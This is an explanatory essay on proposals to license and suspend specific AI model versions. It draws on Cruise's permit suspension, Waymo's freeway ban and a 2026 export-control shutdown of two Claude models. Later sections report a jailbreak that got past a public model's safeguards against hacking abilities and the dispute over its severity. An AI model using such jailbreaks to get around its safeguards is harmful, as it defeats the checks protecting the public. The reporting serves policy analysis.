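# Revocable permits for specific deployed AI model versions

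## What is a revocable permit for a model version?

A revocable permit for a model version is a proposed government authorization that a company would need to hold for as long as it ran that version of an AI model. A regulator could suspend or revoke the permit after a violation. Governments already have this kind of power over drivers, doctors and aircraft, and in October 2023 California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Applying this power to AI is harder, largely because developers often change their models and keep selling them under the same name.

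### Weights, versions and systems

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot called Wren and updates it several times a year. Wren runs on a model, a program that turns a user's message into a reply. How it does so depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training on massive amounts of data changes them until the model can write software or pass the bar exam (Smith 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, which is one reason governments might want to control the weights (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Wren's customers send messages to the company's servers and get replies back, without ever receiving the weights.

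A model version is one fixed set of weights released under a name or number. Suppose a company releases a model called Wren 3 in January. In May it fine-tunes Wren 3, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, in this case a few thousand examples of good tax advice. This changes the weights, so the result is a second version, Wren 3.1. In September the company releases Wren 4, trained from scratch. Developers also fine-tune models for safety. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, describes how OpenAI, the company he heads, had people give feedback on GPT-4's responses after its initial training, partly so that it would refuse harmful requests.

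Wren also changes between those dates without any change to its weights. In March the company rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and connects it to web search. Every week or two it adjusts its safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Users interact with the deployed system, which consists of the model version and its filters, instructions, tools and access rules. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, makes a similar distinction by defining a model as a "component of an information system".

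Some of the risk lies outside the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the abilities and risks of the result depend partly on that software and on the computing power behind it. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on an answer. If Wren 3 worked this way, the company could make it more capable by raising a time limit. It could also make the model safer to offer by tightening the classifier. A regulator who looked only at the weights would miss both changes.

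### What a permit changes

Unlike most products, one that needs a permit can't go on sale until a regulator approves it. The company would have to apply for a permit for Wren 3, submit its test results and wait for a decision. Once it had the permit, it could run Wren 3 until the regulator suspended or revoked the permit. A suspension is temporary and ends when the company meets stated conditions or when a set time runs out. A typical condition would be to fix a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A revocation has no end date, and the company must apply again from the beginning.

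Governments can also order a recall, ask a court for an injunction, or impose a fine, even if no permit was ever issued.

| Measure | Who must act first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permit requirement | The company applies | The version stays off the market |
| Suspension | The regulator issues an order | The version keeps running. After an order, it stays off until the company meets the conditions or time runs out |
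| Revocation | The regulator issues an order | The version keeps running. After an order, it stays off until the company wins a new permit |
| Recall | The maker or a regulator identifies a fault | The product stays on sale and in use |
| Court injunction | A government or private party sues and persuades a judge | The product stays on sale |
| Fine | A regulator or court establishes a violation | The product stays on sale, and can remain there after the company pays |

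Much of the argument over permits is about who is harmed by delay. The developer loses months of sales when a licensing office is slow, while the public stays exposed to the fault when a recall is slow. To suspend a permit, the regulator must first justify the order. After that, the developer has the stronger reason to hurry.

A U.S. Senate bill from December 2024, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, combined several of these measures. It would have let an official ban a model before release, let the Attorney General seek court orders, and set fines of up to $1 million a day. A very large developer might decide to pay those fines, which would total at most $365 million a year. Anyone who knowingly defied the ban would also have faced up to ten years in prison.

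### Four things a permit can attach to

A government could attach the permit to the company, the model version, a particular use, or the operator, which is the business that runs the model for its users and may not be the developer. If testers found that Wren 3.1 helps people break into hospital networks and the government suspended the permit, the suspension would stop different things depending on which of these four the permit covered.

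A suspended company would have to switch off Wren 3, Wren 3.1 and any other AI product under the permit, and could not release Wren 4. Senator Lindsey Graham described this sort of threat at a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, suggesting that developers would have an incentive to do things right "if you could actually be taken out of business" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). But a suspension would cut off customers of the company's sound products as well as the faulty one, so a regulator may hesitate to act at all.

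Suspending the permit for Wren 3.1 alone is a smaller step. That version would shut down everywhere it runs, including the company's own app and any bank or hospital software built on it, and the company could move everyone back to Wren 3 the same day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked at the same hearing for a monitoring agency with "authority to call things back" after release, which is closer to a recall but also targets the product. Because Wren 3.1 was built from Wren 3, the older version may have the same flaw. If it does, the suspension achieves little until the regulator suspends Wren 3 too.

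Revoking a permit for a use would stop the company from offering any version of Wren for that use, such as testing network security, but every version could still draft letters. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating uses rather than the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono answered that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with a fraud, and doubted that rules about uses could separate the two. This is a serious objection for a general-purpose chatbot, because someone planning a break-in doesn't have to choose a category of use before asking for help.

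Finally, the operator could hold the permit. A hospital group, for example, might run Wren 3.1 for its patients with its own instructions and filters. If a regulator suspended the group's permit, that service would end, but the same weights would keep running everywhere else. Suspension would therefore address a fault in the hospital group's setup but not one in the weights. Operator permits also become unwieldy when a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, because anyone who downloads them can become an operator.

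These permits could also apply at different stages of a model's life. Smith imagines Microsoft holding a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI needing one license to develop a model and another to deploy it. A version permit belongs at the deployment stage. Smith warns that regulating only that stage would leave a gap, because a rival country could steal a powerful model during training, before anyone had applied to release it.

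### Three choices in the design

Whoever drafts a version permit has to decide what it covers, what ends it, and what becomes of it when the model changes.

A permit that covered only Wren 3's weights would let the company switch off the safety classifier without breaking any rule. A permit for the whole deployed system would prevent that, but each routine adjustment of the classifier might then need approval, including urgent fixes for jailbreaks. A drafter could instead write a permit that names the weights and lists the safeguards that must stay in place, though somebody would still have to judge whether a rewritten classifier was as good as the old one.

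A permit's trigger is the event or finding that allows a regulator to suspend it, such as a single successful jailbreak, a documented injury, or a missed safety report. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), the fullest early case for licensing, describes conduct bad enough for a developer to lose its access to the market. In this example, a company repeatedly releases models that could significantly aid cybercrime and ignores repeated instructions from the regulator, and billions of dollars of damage follow. Few people would object to acting at that point, but it is very late. The example also concerns a company's record over several models, so it fits a company license better than a version permit.

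Change is the hardest of the three. If the permit lapses whenever the weights change, Wren's developer must reapply several times a year, and safety fixes must wait for review just as new features do. The U.S. Senate bill allowed 90 days for a review. A developer with four new versions a year would spend 360 days of that year waiting if each review took the full 90 days. If the permit instead carries over to each new version, a developer under suspension can evade the suspension by fine-tuning the model slightly and calling it Wren 3.2.

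### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Proposals to license advanced AI gained wide attention with the hearing of May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He did not define "effort". He also wanted each model to pass tests before deployment, which suggests a license for every model, yet he agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a developer out of business. In his written testimony, he was more cautious, recommending "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold without mentioning that a license could be taken away. He told Hirono that he had much more powerful future systems in mind and that the models of the day did not call for a licensing agency.

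Two months later Anderljung and colleagues came closest to a version permit. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a deployment license that a developer would need before widely releasing each new frontier model (one of the most capable models), and would keep only by continuing to show compliance with safety standards. The paper compares this to the approval of medicines. Regulators could revoke these licenses, as financial regulators already can with theirs. A footnote allows that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", and Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the systems of 2023. Their discussion of licensing does not specify how much a developer can alter a model before it counts as new.

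Under the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley issued that September, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies developing models like GPT-4 would register with an independent body. Their licenses would depend on programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. Readers differed on what would be licensed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote of licensing firms, while the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) praised the framework for "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models". The wording supports CSET's reading, because the conditions concern how a developer runs its business and the audits are of "companies seeking licenses". The framework has no provision for suspending or revoking a license, although a license with continuing conditions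 would make little sense without one.

In April 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed licensing the model itself. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in the document archive AGORA, covered only future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would need a license before releasing a model, with tiers based on risk. They could release the weights of low-risk models publicly but could offer riskier models only to vetted customers. The senators did not address whether a license could be withdrawn.

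The same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced S. 5616 that December without the license. Under the bill, a developer would test the model with a government-designed evaluation and notify a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then open a review, but did not have to, and could prohibit deployment if it found insufficient safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If the office did nothing, the developer could generally deploy the model, whereas the April framework would have kept a model off the market if the regulator did not act. The office could prohibit deployment only through a review before release, so if the danger in Wren 3 came to light a month after release, it would have had no permit to suspend and no express power to order the model withdrawn. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

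Support from industry had weakened by then or soon after. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In the states, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding bills failed while more modest ones became law. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order under export-control law led Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the arrival of an AI licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for". Rozenshtein concluded that if the government means to switch such models on and off, Congress will have to give it standards and a defined process.

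## What happened when California suspended Cruise's permits?

California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors (GM) owned about 79 percent of Cruise, which had run driverless cars in the city since September 2021 and charged for rides since June 2022. Three agencies regulated it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise's cars could use public roads, and had issued it three permits: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing with no driver, and one for deployment, meaning a commercial driverless service. The California Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could carry passengers. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, issued no permits but could investigate defects and seek recalls.

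### The crash and the meeting

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay still after others. Cruise explained in an *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA a month later, that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact and so had tried to pull the car over.

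The fullest account of the next day comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators.

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise director posted in the company's internal chat that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators that day. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car for the original collision, and senior executives were preoccupied with making it known that the Nissan had hit the woman first.

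At its meeting with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to let the "video speak for itself." Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the whole video, or tried to, but that a bad internet connection may have frozen or blanked the picture. The firm thought the evidence supported the employees' account, but a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen.

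That same afternoon, Cruise employees showed the full video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials with no technical trouble. The officials asked to see it again as many as half a dozen times. When one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise's staff said it was. The DMV had to learn this from another agency, then asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on October 13. Cruise's driverless service kept running for another 11 days.

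### The suspension orders

On October 24 the DMV suspended the deployment permit in an *Order of Suspension* (2023). It found that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, because a car that pulls over with a person beneath it may be unable to respond safely to crashes involving pedestrians. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at the October 3 meeting.

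The California DMV (2023) needed a separate order to suspend Cruise's driverless testing permit, because the car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit. The DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might behave the same way, and relied on a rule that requires it to suspend a testing permit immediately when a company's practices endanger people on the road. It also treated the omission as a danger, concluding that further testing was an unreasonable risk because the agency could not properly evaluate the cars without the full facts.

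| Permit | Why the DMV suspended it | Cruise's right to a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Cruise had five days to ask, and the DMV then had to hold the hearing within 21 days |
| Driverless testing | Test cars might repeat the maneuver, and Cruise's omission made testing an unreasonable risk | Cruise had 60 days to ask |
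| Testing with a safety driver | The DMV left this permit in force | None needed |

Asking for a hearing would not have paused either suspension. Within constitutional limits, the DMV could suspend the permits first and hear the company afterwards. Cruise's executives had lobbied for a delay, and one of them planned "to beg for 1 day of discussions" with a DMV official. The company received the order by email at 10:28 a.m., just as the DMV announced it publicly. From then on, police could impound any Cruise car operating under a suspended permit.

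Neither order had an end date. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said there is "no set time for a suspension" and that it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met its requirements. It sent Cruise a list of questions to answer first. Several were about the car. Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, what it had changed, and how it had tested the changes. Others were about the company's conduct, so Cruise could not answer them with a software fix. They included why it had not shared complete footage at the start and what it had done to make sure it would in future.

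Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still have tried a repair on California's roads with a person ready to take over. Any permit system would benefit from a similar option, because a company that has to prove a fix works needs somewhere to test it.

### Fines, a recall and GM's exit

KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the Public Utilities Commission quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, paying or not. Two months earlier, the commission had authorized Cruise and its rival Waymo to expand in San Francisco over the city attorney's objections. Peter Finn, a vice president of the Teamsters union, called the DMV's suspension "too little too late" and argued that regulators should make sure the cars are safe before the public encounters them.

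On October 26 Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide, though California's order applied only within the state. It filed a recall report covering 950 vehicles on November 2. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles in total. By then the company had also written a software update that would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision, and installed it in the cars it was testing with safety drivers.

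By its own account, Cruise had a fix for the fault nine days after the suspension, but it did not get its permits back. Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound." By then Cruise had replaced its senior management and laid off much of its staff.

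The penalties took longer. On December 1, the utilities commission had ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million and reported that Cruise had offered $75,000. The commission approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In November, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission makes the law firm's finding about intent seem too favorable to Cruise, although the false report went to NHTSA and the admission did not concern the DMV meeting.

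Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers on May 14, 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), and returned to supervised testing in the Bay Area that fall. It never regained its driverless permits in California. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The federal agency closed its investigation the next month. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) states that Cruise had ceased business and that no version of Cruise's software was running on public roads.

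The suspension alone did not end Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. But the suspension kept Cruise out of its home market for more than a year while Waymo continued to operate there. The three fines, by comparison, totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what GM had already spent.

### What the permit covered

The DMV had issued its permits to Cruise LLC as a manufacturer, so the suspension stopped every driverless car the company ran in California, whatever software it was using. In a federal recall, by contrast, the company files a report identifying the faulty equipment, which for a driverless car can be a piece of software.

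Cruise had recalled software earlier in 2023, after one of its cars ran into the back of a San Francisco bus on March 23. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible middle. The front section had gone out of the car's view, and the software wrongly predicted that the bus would keep moving. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of April 3, Cruise recalled all versions of a January software release and the early versions of a February release, giving their exact version numbers. The recall affected 300 vehicles, all of which Cruise had updated by March 25.

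A version permit would have suited that fault, but a regulator would have had almost no time to use it. The October fault was much harder to tie to one version. Cruise's November recall covered any driverless software that contained its collision detection subsystem over exactly two years. If the DMV had suspended only the version running on October 2, Cruise could have gone back to an older one with the same flaw, just as Wren's developer could return to Wren 3.

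Companies have since defined what a recall covers in other ways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered all software older than a release of November 7, 2024, on 1,212 vehicles. A date is simple to check, but it works only if every later release contains the fix. In 2026 Waymo limited another recall to cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

California's permits did limit how Cruise could use its cars. The DMV approves a service for particular driving conditions, such as areas, road types, speeds and weather. Cruise's original deployment permit, from 2021, allowed driverless cars only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. To operate outside its approved conditions, a company needs the DMV to amend its permit. Routine software releases don't require a new permit, so Cruise could replace its software repeatedly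 in early 2023 and fix the bus fault in two days.

Under rules like these, Wren's developer could retrain the model as often as it liked but would need approval before offering it for a new purpose. The developer could then release safety fixes without waiting for approval, but it could also release a harmful change the same way if the change came as an ordinary update.

### Barring Waymo from freeways

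Full suspension was a blunt response, and the DMV had already tried a milder one. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it impose partial restrictions, such as limits on how many cars operate, where and in what weather. It took a step of this kind against Waymo in November 2026.

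Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25.

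The update did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applied to both the deployment and driverless testing permits.

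A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The restriction stays until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, whereas in June Waymo could decide for itself that a software update was enough and resume.

Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents near Burlingame had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It later filed two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, one for the closed lanes and one because its cars did not reliably stay stopped when police signaled them to. Rivers noted at the end of November that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

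Waymo's cars stayed on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to a Fortune report from November 2026. There was a good safety argument for leaving them there. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

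An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The difference was only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS cautioned that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

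If these figures are even roughly right, a full suspension would have pushed many riders into more dangerous cars. But they are weak evidence about the risk to road crews, and an excellent average safety record doesn't justify tolerating a known hazard that the company can remove. The freeway restriction addressed that hazard and kept most of the safety benefit for riders.

An AI regulator would find it harder to impose partial restrictions like these. A car's software can detect from a map whether the car is on a freeway, and a police officer can see whether it is, but a chatbot often can't determine what a request is for. Partial restrictions on a model would be most practical where the developer controls something definite, such as a connection to a tool or access for a group of customers.

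### Dishonesty and danger

The DMV also pursued Tesla, but that case ended without a suspension. In July 2022 the DMV accused the company of deceiving customers by advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving," although the cars needed a driver's constant attention. After a hearing in 2025, a judge recommended suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. That December the DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before the sales suspension began. Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's license.

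The process took three and a half years and never interrupted Tesla's sales. The threat still worked because the DMV had asked for something specific that Tesla could do quickly. Cruise had no comparable way to satisfy the DMV. It could correct its software in nine days, but it could not undo what happened at the October 3 meeting, and the DMV had no simple test for whether the company had become trustworthy.

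Misleading a regulator is also more damaging than running a misleading advertisement, because the regulator depends on the company for most of its evidence. Cruise itself calculated that the October crash would recur at most once in 10 million miles and reported that the update worked. A DMV official who doubted the company's candor had reason to doubt both claims. A regulator who doubted an AI developer's candor would likewise have reason to doubt the results of safety tests the developer ran itself.

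It is unclear whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had described the dragging on October 3. Quinn Emanuel's phrase about a self-inflicted wound suggests that it would have, and Waymo, which the DMV did not accuse of hiding anything, received a much narrower order. But the DMV also found Cruise's cars unsafe, and Cruise's crash badly hurt someone while Waymo's freeway incidents did not, so comparing the two cases can't show how much the omission mattered.

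Cruise's case shows the value of letting a regulator suspend a permit without proving motive. The DMV suspended the deployment permit because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, without finding that anyone had meant to deceive it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel spent three months investigating intent and still could not establish which video the DMV had watched. If the DMV had needed to prove a deliberate lie, Cruise's cars could have stayed on the road during those months.

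Under a version permit, what the regulator should suspend depends on whether the problem is danger or dishonesty. A dangerous flaw in Wren 3.1 is a reason to stop Wren 3.1 and any other version that shares the flaw. If the developer hid test results, other versions are also a concern, because the same people may have prepared the evidence for Wren 3 and will prepare it for Wren 4. California could respond to dishonesty by suspending the company's permits because they belonged to the company. A regulator that licensed only versions would need another power, such as suspending every version whose approval relied on evidence it no longer trusts.

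## What happened when the US government had two Claude models taken offline?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take two Claude models offline, three days after their release. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but Anthropic had needed no permit, so the Commerce Department used export-control law instead. It told the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the requirement on June 30, and access returned the next day.

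### Nineteen days offline

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic's software sent its users' requests about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology to another model, Opus 4.8.

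Anthropic released both models on June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the night of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report that it had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

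A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. "Until further notice," he wrote, Anthropic would need a license to give either model to any foreign person "wherever located". A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quoted these terms and said Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

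Lutnick sent two more letters that month, easing the restrictions in stages.

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign national | License required for every foreign national | Nobody, because Anthropic switched both off |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed organizations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's own | License still required | The listed organizations could use Mythos 5 |
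| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed | The public could use Fable 5 from July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed with selected partners |

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had the weaker safeguards, presumably because the department could choose who used it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that all the organizations on it were American. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

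### An export license for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on civilian goods and technology. To control something new, it ordinarily proposes a rule and takes public comments. It can also send an "is informed" letter to notify one company that a particular export now requires a license, effective immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

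The letter also let the department skip much of the government's internal review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick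 whether he had followed the public notice and interagency steps that they understood the section to require. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), gave him until June 26 to answer.

The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis. But Lutnick applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, which the firm called unprecedented.

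### Is using a model an export?

Even if the government can control a model as a technology, export law applies only if somebody exports it. Sending the weights to a server in another country would clearly be an export. Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco direct access to them would probably be one too, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But ordinary users of Fable 5 never received the weights. They sent messages to Anthropic's servers and got replies, as customers of the imaginary chatbot Wren do.

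BIS had long treated that kind of use as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not release it. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that many members thought the government lacked the power to control remote access, though it doesn't prove they were right, since Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt.

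One of the department's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks Fable 5 enough questions could copy some of its abilities without ever seeing the weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can, with enough work, figure out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs.

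Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that the model's replies are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, and replies do reach the user. This theory fits the danger better but the order less well, because Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. A control on the weights would have had a stronger legal basis but would have reached only some of Anthropic's employees, so the department's legal case was weakest for the people the order affected most.

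Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5. It said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A lawyer at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no judge ruled on that question, and the department could send another such letter while its legal authority to do so remained uncertain.

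### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, set out the administration's case in a post on X on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the safeguards separating the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that a company known for its attention to safety had put its consumer product first. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, where Sacks says his account is what he believes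 after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand.

Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak existed but called it narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Before release, the government, Anthropic's staff and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

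Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code.

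Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the findings. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

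The tests show that this jailbreak gave an attacker little that was new, but they don't rule out that someone could have extended it. Officials had reason to worry about any hole in Fable 5's safeguards, which stood between the public and a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. However, they published no evidence that this one led further, and on the public record Anthropic has the better argument about the jailbreak itself. Whether it responded quickly enough is harder to judge. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. Anthropic's side says it had 90 minutes and no details.

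### A new classifier

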